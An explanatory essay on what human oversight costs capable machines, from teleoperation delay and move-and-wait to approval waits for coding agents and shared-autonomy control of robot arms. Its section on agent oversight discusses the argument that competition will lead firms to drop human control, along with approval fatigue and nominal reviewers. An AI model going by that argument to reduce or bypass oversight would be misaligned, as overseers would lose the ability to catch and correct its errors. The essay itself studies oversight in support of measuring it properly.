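# The performance cost of keeping humans in control of capable agents

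## What human control costs and how to measure it

People keep control of capable machines in many ways. A surgeon steers a robot's instruments from another room. Mission planners send a rover its route for the day. A programmer approves commands before a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps) runs them. Under such control, a machine usually does less than it could alone. The *oversight cost* is the performance a system loses, compared with acting alone, because a person must control, approve or supervise it.

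Some writers on AI argue that if human control slows a system down, rivals who give up that control will win, and eventually everyone will give it up. Others dispute this.

The premise is plausible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that effective oversight can add significant costs to using agents and undermine their main selling point, that they can work on their own. Whether the prediction follows depends on how large the costs are and who bears them. Assessing either requires some definitions.

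### From direct control to full autonomy

The usual scale for measuring human control is the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. In the version that later writers usually cite, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

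For human control, the important division is between levels 6 and 7, because at level 7 and above nobody can stop an action before it happens. A system whose veto window is shorter than a person's reaction time is in practice at level 7, even if it is documented as level 6.

| Form of control | What the person does | What the machine does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (teleoperation) | Steers each movement from a distance | Follows | 1 |
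| Shared autonomy | Gives commands while the task runs | Combines them with its own commands | No single level |
| Supervisory control | Sets goals or waypoints | Carries them out and reports back | 6 or 7 within each instruction |
| Approval | Allows or refuses each proposed action | Proposes an action and waits | 5 |
| Full autonomy | Sets goals and limits | Acts, with nobody approving single actions or able to stop them in time | 7 to 10 |

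Real systems fit only loosely on a single scale of automation. Sheridan and two colleagues later split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), since a machine can do nearly all of one and almost none of another. Supervisory control is also hard to place on the scale, because the machine acts alone for a while and then stops for new instructions. In the late 1970s, an MIT laboratory was developing a robot arm that worked this way. The operator taught it to take a nut off a bolt by gripping the nut, turning it half a circle and pulling. If the pull met too much resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and began again. Once the nut came free, the arm returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

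### Where the performance goes

Four things eat into performance: latency, bandwidth, limited attention, and human judgement that is worse than the machine's.

Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of its signal. When a person steers a robot from a distance, delays add up as the command travels out, the controller processes it, the arm moves and the video travels back. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes how the operator can no longer tell where the arm currently is, overshoots the target, waits for the video to catch up and then corrects backwards.

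When an agent needs approval, the delay comes from waiting for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that work for one person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other has a question of its own. Both have stopped to wait for the person, who is only occasionally available.

Picture quality for a remote operator can drop abruptly when bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry per second, falls. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) used an emulated network to test robots that work inside blood vessels. Added delay hardly changed operators' ratings of the picture, which stayed near 4 on a five-point scale, but cutting bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits per second lowered the median rating from 4 to 1.

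On a bad network, several faults usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *TeleSim* (Deng, Yuan and Zou, 2025) recorded 300 attempts to pick up a small plastic block with a remote arm and drop it into a receptacle, over three simulated networks. Between the best network and the worst, the average time rose from 117.7 to 378.8 seconds and the success rate fell from 92% to 28%, but bandwidth, delay, jitter (unevenness in the delay) and data loss all worsened together. On the middle network, the task took 205.9 seconds and the success rate was 72%, even though the picture was slightly better than the best network's on both of the measures used. A blurred picture therefore didn't cause that decline. The most likely cause is the delay, which rose from 100 to 400 milliseconds.

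Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, think the operator has replaced the network as the main obstacle for most remote work. They compare what four fields need, from under 50 milliseconds of delay for precise industrial work to under 500 for care robots, with what 5G mobile networks offer, and judge 5G good enough for all four under favourable conditions. Their experiment only weakly supports the claim about operators. Five people guided a loop along a wire with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds, and their performance still varied strongly with experience. The study did not measure workload.

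One person can also supervise only a limited number of machines. Roboticists call the number that one person can supervise without loss of performance the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculate it by dividing a robot's activity time (how long it keeps working usefully on one instruction) by its interaction time (how long the person needs to give that instruction). If each robot works for ten minutes on two minutes of instruction, the fan-out is five, and adding a sixth robot would leave one of them idle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long a person can leave it alone.

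In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. They add that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. So an extra approval takes a few minutes and may also make the other reviews less careful. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly warns that too much oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating and can make the reviews worse.

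Even a well-rested person with a perfect link may, through bad judgement, overrule a machine that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and discusses a pair of contrasting results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, four points lower than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who know a task better than the AI also know better when to trust it.

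A person made the final decision in nearly all of the pooled experiments. When the AI was better than the person, the two together scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. When the person was better, the two together scored 0.46 standard deviations above the person alone. If this holds for newer systems, a better AI can turn an overseer who improves performance into one who reduces it, even if the overseer does not change.

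### What a fair comparison looks like

Oversight cost is the difference in performance between a system running with human oversight and the same system running without it. Much of the research never tests the system alone. A study that compares people helped by AI with people working unaided measures what the AI adds, but not what the person adds or takes away.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 measurements of how people with generative AI compare with people alone. Only 171 of these included a test of the AI alone. People with AI beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the measurements that included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working separately. The comparison with unaided people cannot show how much performance is lost by keeping a person involved. The *TeleSim*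 figures have a similar gap, since they compare a person on a good link with a person on a bad one and include no test of the arm working by itself.

The agent must also be the same in both runs. Comparing last year's agent under supervision with this year's agent without it would mix the effect of supervision with improvements in the software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, which in principle allows the same agent to be tested at different levels of autonomy. It sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before every action.

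Measuring only speed can make unsupervised agents look better than they are, because human oversight is often meant to prevent rare but serious failures. Average accuracy can also hide these failures, since one deleted database barely changes the average. Evaluations should therefore report speed, quality and harm side by side, and the three can't simply be added together. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agent developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

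*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a usable method. It sets a level of reliability and looks for the least human review needed to reach it. The trial used 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Over a thousand cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, despite the models' nearly equal accuracy. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

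Keeping a person in control can also improve performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents with a person in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones. In those cases, a competitor who removes the person falls behind.

None of these figures means much if the person was only nominally in control, because a reviewer who approves everything without checking adds little time or effort. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a single low-level command. It recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much effort that takes, and whether the system recovers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

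### An invented job with fifteen waits

In a hypothetical example, an agent does a job in 60 steps of 10 seconds each, which takes 10 minutes. If it must stop at 15 of those steps and wait 2 minutes each time for a person's approval, the waits add 30 minutes. The job then takes 40 minutes, four times as long.

Next year's agent is twice as fast. Alone it needs 5 minutes. The person is no faster than before, so the supervised job takes 35 minutes, seven times as long. In general, with $n$ steps of $s$ seconds and $k$ waits of $w$ seconds, the slowdown is

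$$\frac{ns + kw}{ns} = 1 + \frac{kw}{ns}.$$

As $s$ shrinks, the ratio grows without limit. Doubling the agent's speed halves the time the unsupervised job takes but shortens the supervised job by only an eighth. This calculation underlies the fear that human control will become increasingly hard to sustain as machines improve.

Fifteen stops in 60 steps is one every four steps, which is plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The two-minute wait is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

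The ratio also omits the absolute loss, which is 30 minutes for both agents, and the time that approvals save by preventing mistakes. Suppose the approvals prevent a mistake that would take an eight-hour working day to repair. They save as much time as they take if the agent would otherwise make that mistake in one job out of sixteen. This break-even rate is the same for the slow agent and the fast one, so whether the approvals save time overall depends on how often each agent would make the mistake.

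An approval can also delay the agent for longer than it occupies the person. If each approval takes only 20 seconds of the person's attention and the request spends the rest of the two minutes in a queue, a 40-minute job takes 5 minutes of attention. One person could then serve eight such agents, provided their requests did not overlap too often. Each job would still take 40 minutes, but the eight agents together would finish one every 5 minutes on average.

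### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The prediction that competition will remove the human needs three conditions, all at once.

Human control would have to reduce performance substantially before most firms took on new risks to remove it. Few would do so for a 2% gain, though even that might tempt them in a contest decided by small margins. A sevenfold delay would give them a much stronger reason.

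Human control must also worsen something rivals compete on before it puts a business at a disadvantage. The fifteen waits would ruin a business that sells instant answers, but would hardly affect one that sells finished jobs by the day and can run eight agents at once. Where customers, insurers or courts punish harm, a rival that leaves its agents unsupervised may lose instead.

Finally, there may be no lighter form of control that recovers the loss. If the person in the example approved only the 3 riskiest steps, the slower agent's job would drop from 40 minutes to 16, and the faster agent's from 35 to 11. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on whether the dangerous errors occur in those 3 steps, which planted errors could test. A design that saves time by moving from level 5 to level 7 gives up control, because the person only hears about each action afterwards.

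## Working a robot through a delay

A delay on a remote link usually lengthens a task by far more than the delay itself, because the operator has to wait through it again at each correction. Thomas Sheridan, who later helped write the ten-level scale of automation, studied the problem with William Ferrell at MIT in the early 1960s. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they had operators grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions and close its two fingers. The apparatus delayed the operators' commands by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Operators could see the hand directly, so only the commands were late. A late picture would have the same effect on the operator, who would still see the result of each movement one full delay after making it.

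### Move and wait

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to study more complex tasks. Without being instructed to, most operators made a movement, held still until they could see the result, and then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". It made their performance so regular that he could predict how long a task would take under delay from trials without delay.

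In simplified form, the prediction is

$$T = T_0 + N(d + r),$$

where $T_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ is the number of moves, $d$ is the round-trip delay and $r$ is the operator's reaction time. Take an invented task with 10 seconds of work, 8 moves and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With a delay of 1 second it takes 20.4 seconds, and with a delay of 3 seconds it takes 36.4. The fuller equation in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) adds one more delay at the end, which would make the two times 21.4 and 39.4 seconds.

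As with the agent that stops for approvals, a faster machine does not shorten the waits. If a faster arm halved the 10 seconds of work, the task would still take 31.4 seconds at a 3-second delay.

Ferrell's hand was much simpler than the arms people wanted to use. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested three people on an arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one video tape through two recorders placed apart. All three operators moved and waited, though nobody had told them to. They stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, and every task took about ten times as long as with a live picture. Each wait added slightly more than the delay, as the formula implies. Like the *TeleSim* trials, Black's did not test the arm working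 alone.

The delay affected precise work most. A tighter hole in the plate made the final fitting significantly slower when the picture was delayed, but made little difference when it was live. This agrees with Ferrell's finding that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance the hand must cover to the error the task allows.

To illustrate the logarithm, suppose each movement leaves an error of a quarter of the distance it was supposed to cover. Starting 64 cm away, an operator gets within 1 cm in three moves, within 0.25 cm in four and within about 0.06 cm in five. Every fourfold gain in precision requires one more move. That extra move is barely noticeable with a live picture, but it added almost four seconds in Black's laboratory.

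### Why steering continuously fails

Suppose a robot arm moves at 5 cm per second over a link with a 1-second round trip, and the operator sends a stop command when the picture shows the gripper at its target. By the time the command takes effect, the gripper is 5 cm past the target, plus the distance it moved while the operator reacted. The operator reverses the arm, and it overshoots in the other direction for the same reason.

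Whether these swings die out depends on how hard the operator corrects. Let $x$ be the gap between gripper and target, and suppose the operator always moves the arm at a speed of $k$ times the gap in the picture. The picture is $d$ seconds out of date, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d).$$

If $kd$ is below about 0.37, the gap closes without overshoot. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the gripper swings past the target but eventually settles. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the one before. With $k = 1$, the gripper would overshoot but settle at a 1-second delay, and the operator would lose control of it at 2 seconds. To avoid any overshoot at 2 seconds, the operator would have to correct less than a fifth as hard.

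Waiting removes the problem because the picture is accurate again once the arm has stood still for a full round trip. Each correction then starts from the arm's true position, so errors don't build on each other. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) borrow this method for remote driving, adding an "act-and-wait" strategy to the driver's commands to keep the vehicle stable.

Some remote arms push back on the operator's hand with the forces the gripper meets, which makes a delay harder to work around. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, explains that a continuous push that arrives late makes the system unstable. The push moves the hand that is steering, so the operator can't ignore it by sitting still, as they could with a late picture. Sheridan suggests passing on only sudden or large forces, briefly, and weakening the operator's commands while the operator feels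 them.

Black switched off force feedback. Without it, operators sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could only move upwards, and they could waste several cycles of moving and waiting before they noticed. Even an operator's breathing could shift the control arm enough to spoil a careful alignment, so Black recommended a brake to lock the arm during each wait.

### How much delay people can tolerate

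Operators stop steering continuously at surprisingly short delays. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) had four people guide a probe into holes with a simulated arm, at delays from 0 to 2 seconds. At 0.25 seconds, the shortest nonzero delay, they were already pausing after each move to see its result. Completion time rose linearly with delay, but alignment got no worse. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, which probably explains why the delay slowed them down without making them less accurate.

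Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten people to drive a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. The first significant drop in speed and the first significant rise in deviation from the path both came between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern that usually accompanies a higher mental workload. The operators may have been working harder to keep up their performance at delays too short to visibly reduce it.

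Chen and colleagues propose 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, partly because neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500 milliseconds. This seems a weak basis for a limit, because performance had already declined well before 400 milliseconds and they tested no delay above 500. With ten participants, they could also easily have missed a real difference between neighbouring delays.

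*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* found a lower threshold of about 100 milliseconds of total delay, below which further reductions brought little improvement. Operators moved a simulated gripper to targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm as quickly as they could, with ten trials for each combination of size and delay. Reaching the 2 cm target took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds added.

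The added time in these trials was about 60 times the added delay. Operators at these short delays probably kept trying to steer, overshot and had to undo their corrections, which can take longer than stopping to wait. Waiting after each move would have added that much time only if they made about 60 moves to reach one target, which is hard to believe.

*ExtremControl* (2026) describes a system in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot copies the movements of an operator's body. The robot hit back ping-pong balls, balanced a ball on a paddle and stacked cubes, with ten trials of each task at four delays. The results were quite different from task to task.

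| Approximate total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time ball stayed balanced | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

With ten trials, the difference between 80% and 60% is two balls, so the individual steps mean little, but the overall decline is too large to dismiss. Increasing the delay from 50 to 200 milliseconds cut ping-pong returns by three quarters but made cube stacking only a third slower.

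With move-and-wait, an operator avoids errors by taking more time, so it works only when the task allows extra time. The operator can pause when handling cubes, which stay where they are, but will miss a moving ball by waiting for a better picture. *Hidden Variables* tested stationary targets, and its finding that little is gained by cutting the delay below 100 milliseconds probably applies only to those. By contrast, the humanoid's balancing time doubled when the delay was cut from 100 to 50 milliseconds.

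*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* shows the same effect within a single task. People followed a path with a remote instrument, and when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds they began to pause between movements, which took longer but kept them on the path. When the experimenters forced them to keep pace, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

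The effect of a delay also depends on how fast the robot moves and how precise the task is. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second over a link with a 200-millisecond delay is up to 2 cm from where the operator thinks it is. That is the full width of the smallest target in *Hidden Variables* but a quarter of the width of the largest. This may also be why operators start waiting at such different delays across experiments, from 1.5 seconds in the path-following task down to 200 or 300 milliseconds for many users of a surgical robot in *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*. A single maximum delay for all remote work would be stricter than some jobs need and too long to be safe for others.

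Practice helps only up to a point. Black's operators overshot less as they gained experience, and the path-following study found a strong learning effect. But people do not seem able to adapt their reflexes to a delayed image. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites experiments by the psychologist Richard Held and colleagues in which this adaptation was essentially impossible at delays as short as 0.3 seconds.

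### Delay inside the robot

Much of the delay in modern systems comes from the robot and its software, where engineers can reduce it. *ExtremControl* estimates from published videos that ten earlier humanoid systems had total delays of about 180 to more than 700 milliseconds. At those delays, the *ExtremControl* robot would have missed most of the ping-pong balls, even with the operator in the same room.

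One cause is the way the robot's joints follow commands. A typical controller pulls each joint towards a target position and resists fast movement, so a moving joint always trails its target. *ExtremControl* also gives the joint a fraction $\eta$ of the target's own speed. The lag is then roughly

$$\frac{2(1-\eta)}{\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the joint's natural frequency, a measure of how quickly it responds. At 10 radians per second, the formula gives a lag of 200 milliseconds with $\eta = 0$ and 20 milliseconds with $\eta = 0.9$. Too high a fraction makes the joint overshoot. The actual saving was about 70 milliseconds, presumably because the robot's learned control software was already making up for part of the lag. Total delay came down to 54 milliseconds with wired motion capture and 64 with a wireless virtual-reality headset.

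Other delays are easy to overlook. *Hidden Variables* describes filters that smooth out jerky commands. These take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute but can make the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds. A slow gripper delays each pick-and-place twice, when it closes and when it opens, so 100 milliseconds of extra gripper lag adds about 200 milliseconds to each one.

Awkward controls can slow an operator as much as a moderate delay, and they can be improved without taking any decisions away from the operator. Pennington's operators took more than three times as long when they moved the arm joint by joint as when they set the probe's direction and a computer worked out the joint movements. In *Hidden Variables*, operators took 35.7 seconds to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table when they used hand controllers for every part of a mobile robot, and 16.7 seconds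 when software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head.

### When the link is too thin for a good picture

The bandwidth a video needs depends on its frame rate, the number of pixels in each frame and the number of bits per pixel after compression. When the available bandwidth falls, at least one of these has to fall too, and each reduction affects the operator differently.

A lower frame rate works much like extra latency. At 5 frames per second, each picture stays on the screen for 200 milliseconds, so the operator's view is on average 100 milliseconds older than it would be on a continuous feed. On a link with a 150-millisecond delay, that brings the total to 250 milliseconds, which is in the range where Chen and colleagues' drivers slowed down.

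Lower resolution hides small errors. If a picture 320 dots wide covers a metre of workbench, each dot represents about 3 mm, and the operator cannot reliably see a 2 mm misalignment. Depth is even harder to judge. Black's operators worked from a single camera with about 250 lines of resolution and often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. With a live picture, they learned to judge depth by moving the arm rapidly back and forth around the target. With a 3.5-second delay, they could no longer compensate for the poor picture this way.

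When parts of the signal never arrive, which is called packet loss, the system can either request the missing data again, which adds at least another round trip, or continue without it, which leaves the picture frozen or smeared. Most compressed video records only what has changed since earlier frames, so one loss can spoil the picture until the next complete frame arrives. This may partly explain why picture quality collapsed so suddenly in the tests of blood-vessel robots.

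Pennington expected bandwidth to limit the control of spacecraft through relay satellites too, and thought the spacecraft would probably have to process its video before sending it. But the more a machine selects and summarises what it sees, the more the operator depends on its judgement about what matters.

The US defence research agency DARPA deliberately restricted communications with the robots at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015. Robots had an hour to complete eight tasks modelled on a disaster site, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. While a robot was indoors, the organisers repeatedly cut its fast video link for up to about half a minute at a time, but kept a slow link of 9,600 bits per second open. DARPA wanted to reproduce the poor communications of a real disaster and to reward robots that could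 make progress without constant steering.

The link was fast enough for an operator to follow the robot's posture and send it short instructions, but too slow for steering by video. A greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 614,400 bits and would take 64 seconds to send. Compressed to a twentieth of its size, it would still take more than 3 seconds. The positions of 30 joints, at 16 bits each, come to only 480 bits and take a twentieth of a second.

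Many teams used supervisory control. The operator marked a valve or a door handle in a three-dimensional scan, the software planned the reach, and the operator checked the plan before the robot carried it out. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, did so in under 45 minutes. The contest did not test the same robots with a perfect link or without operators, so the results don't measure how much time the poor link added. They do show that people could still make the important decisions over a link far too poor for direct control.

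### Showing the operator what will happen

A *predictive display* helps the operator work despite the delay by showing where the arm is about to be. In the version described by Sheridan (1984) in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, the operator's commands go to the remote arm and to a computer model of it at the same time. The computer draws the model as a line figure over the delayed video. The figure moves immediately, and the real arm follows it on the screen one signal round trip later. If the operator stops for that long, the two line up. A later NASA version, described in *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, replaced the line figure with a realistic "phantom" robot whose perspective and lighting helped the operator judge depth.

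The display saves time by reducing the number of waits. Operators can see where a movement will end before the video shows it, so they can safely do more before they stop. In the invented task with a 3-second delay, combining eight moves into three would cut the time by 45%, from 36.4 seconds to 19.9.

Measured savings are about this size, though the records are not very clear. Sheridan reports that the technique reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that tasks took 50% to 150% longer without the display, which would be a saving of 33% to 60%. Later writers credit the MIT experiments of the same period with savings of over 70% on simple tasks. Even with a 70% saving, a task that the delay had made ten times longer would take about three times as long as with a live picture.

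A predictive display is only as good as its model. The computer can calculate the arm's path through empty space quite accurately from the operator's commands, but it has much less information about a block that slips, a stiff door or a person who walks into view. The prediction is therefore least reliable at the moment of contact, which is often when the operator most needs it. Farajiparvar and colleagues review newer methods that use neural networks to predict the robot's path or the delay itself, but they still regard time delay as an unsolved problem.

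One remedy is to let the arm respond to contact by itself. In *Hidden Variables*, experienced operators opened doors, wiped a whiteboard and carried a box with two robot hands. They succeeded in 80% to 87% of trials when the arm rigidly followed their commands, and in every trial when it yielded to resistance. Yielding also reduced the peak force on the door from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. These trials had no added delay, but a delay would probably make the advantage larger, since a distant operator would learn of a jammed hinge only after the arm had been pushing against it.

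Sheridan points out that supervisory control can help even without a delay, because a computer at the remote site can react to a slipping object or an imminent collision faster than a distant person can. It also changes what counts as a move in Ferrell's formula. If the operator gives two instructions, "grasp the block" and "put it on the shelf", and the arm's computer works out the movements, the invented task takes 16.6 seconds at a 3-second delay. The operator still chooses which block to move and where it goes, but can no longer correct the grip as it closes. Some systems fall between these two instructions and continuous steering, blending the person's commands with the machine's own while the arm is moving.

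## Sharing control between person and machine

Steering a robot arm's gripper to an object with a joystick is difficult. The arm's computer can plan a precise path, but only the person knows which object to pick up. In shared autonomy, the computer predicts the goal from the person's first commands, calculates its own command for reaching it, and blends that command with the person's. Asking the person to name the goal would be simpler, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) points out that this is hard for some users and impossible for others, such as some people who control a robot through a brain interface.

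### From a guess to a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, start from a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table. For each one, the computer adds the path so far to the best way of finishing it, and compares the total with the best path from the start. If the person's path would be a long detour on the way to an object, the person probably wants a different one. In symbols,

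$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\text{detour}(G)},$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability of goal $G$ before the movement began and the detour is the extra cost of the person's path.

Suppose a cup stands 50 cm from the gripper, ahead and to the right, and a bottle stands the same distance away, ahead and to the left. The person moves the gripper 10 cm straight towards the cup. Reaching the bottle from there would make the whole path about 8 cm longer than the direct one. If every 4 cm of detour halves a goal's probability, the cup is now four times as likely as the bottle, or 80% to 20%.

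The computer then plans a movement towards the cup and blends it with the person's command:

$$\text{executed command} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{human} + \alpha\times\text{machine}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person controls the gripper directly, and at $\alpha = 1$ the machine controls it alone. If the person's aim drifts, the joystick might command 10 cm per second straight ahead while the machine commands 8 cm per second ahead and 6 to the right. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gripper moves at 9 cm per second ahead and 3 to the right, which corrects half of the sideways error. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the same formula when a person corrects a robot that is learning a task, and then trains the robot on the blended movement.

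The choice of $\alpha$ decides how much the person's command counts. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude from a user study that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. An earlier experiment of theirs used a simple measure of confidence,

$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the predicted target and $D$ is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If $D$ is 80 cm, a cup 40 cm away gives a confidence of 0.5, and at 20 cm it rises to 0.75. With weak assistance, $\alpha$ rises with confidence but stops at a ceiling, so the person always keeps some influence. With strong assistance, the machine takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

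Distance is a crude guide to what a person wants, because a hand that passes close to the bottle on its way to the cup produces high confidence that the person wants the bottle. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) adds that finding a rule for $\alpha$ that suits different people and tasks can be tedious. Users can instead tune the assistance themselves. In a pilot study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, all 17 participants, including four with spinal cord injuries, settled on a setting.

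### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that picks one goal and then assists can do little while several goals are about equally likely. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built one that helps with all of them at once. For each movement $a$ that the arm could make next, the computer estimates the cost $Q_g(a)$ of finishing the task if the goal is $g$. It then weights these costs by the probability of each goal,

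$$Q(a) = \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(a),$$

and looks for a movement that makes the total small. In the example, moving straight ahead brings the gripper closer to both the cup and the bottle, so the arm can start forward before the computer knows which one the person wants. If the gripper is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the arm waits for the person to lead.

The calculation assumes that the computer will know the goal at the next step. This is false, but it makes the problem small enough to solve while the arm is moving. The system also penalizes movements that depart from the person's command. The command influences the computer's choice, but the arm receives only the movement the computer chooses, with no fixed share of the command mixed in. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) calls this kind of arrangement policy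 shaping.

### Guides that only restrict movement

*Virtual fixtures* give the machine a much smaller role. They are boundaries or guides in the control software that constrain a tool the way a ruler constrains a pencil. Some hold the tool close to a path, and others keep it out of a forbidden region. If the person commands 8 cm per second along a straight path and 6 cm per second sideways, a rigid fixture removes all the sideways movement. A soft one that lets a quarter through reduces the sideways speed to 1.5 cm per second.

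A plain fixture never starts a movement, so the tool stops when the person stops pushing, whereas a blended system with its own plan can keep the tool moving. But a rigid fixture in the wrong place blocks correct movements, for instance after the patient or the workpiece has shifted. Some adaptive fixtures therefore guide more firmly as the computer estimates the person's intent with more confidence, up to a fixed maximum.

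### A brain–computer interface with a copilot

Shared autonomy brings some of its largest gains when the person's own commands are very poor. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested shared autonomy on people who steered a cursor and a robot arm with their brain activity. They wore a cap that records electrical signals through the scalp. This avoids the risks of surgery, but the signals are much noisier than those from an implant.

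Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. He tried to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up, and kept still to go down. The others moved their hands and feet. A neural network and a filter turned the signals into a direction and speed, and the AI copilot used that output.

In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. The targets were 2.3 cm wide and about 8 cm from the centre of the screen. The copilot estimated how likely each target was to be the intended one and pulled the cursor towards each in proportion to that likelihood, as electric charges would. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that with the copilot's help the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the others 2.1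 times as many.

*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found no significant change in how long participants took to first touch the target, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. So the participants still did much of the work of reaching the target, and the copilot supplied the precision they lacked once they were there.

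The arm's copilot had an even narrower job. A camera detected the positions of four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the participant steered the gripper above them. The copilot picked up a block when the gripper came within 2.5 cm of it, and put the block down when the gripper came within 2.5 cm of a cross. It did not steer the arm in between. Without the copilot, the participant had to hover near one spot for four seconds to trigger a grasp or a release.

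| Participant | Blocks moved correctly without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

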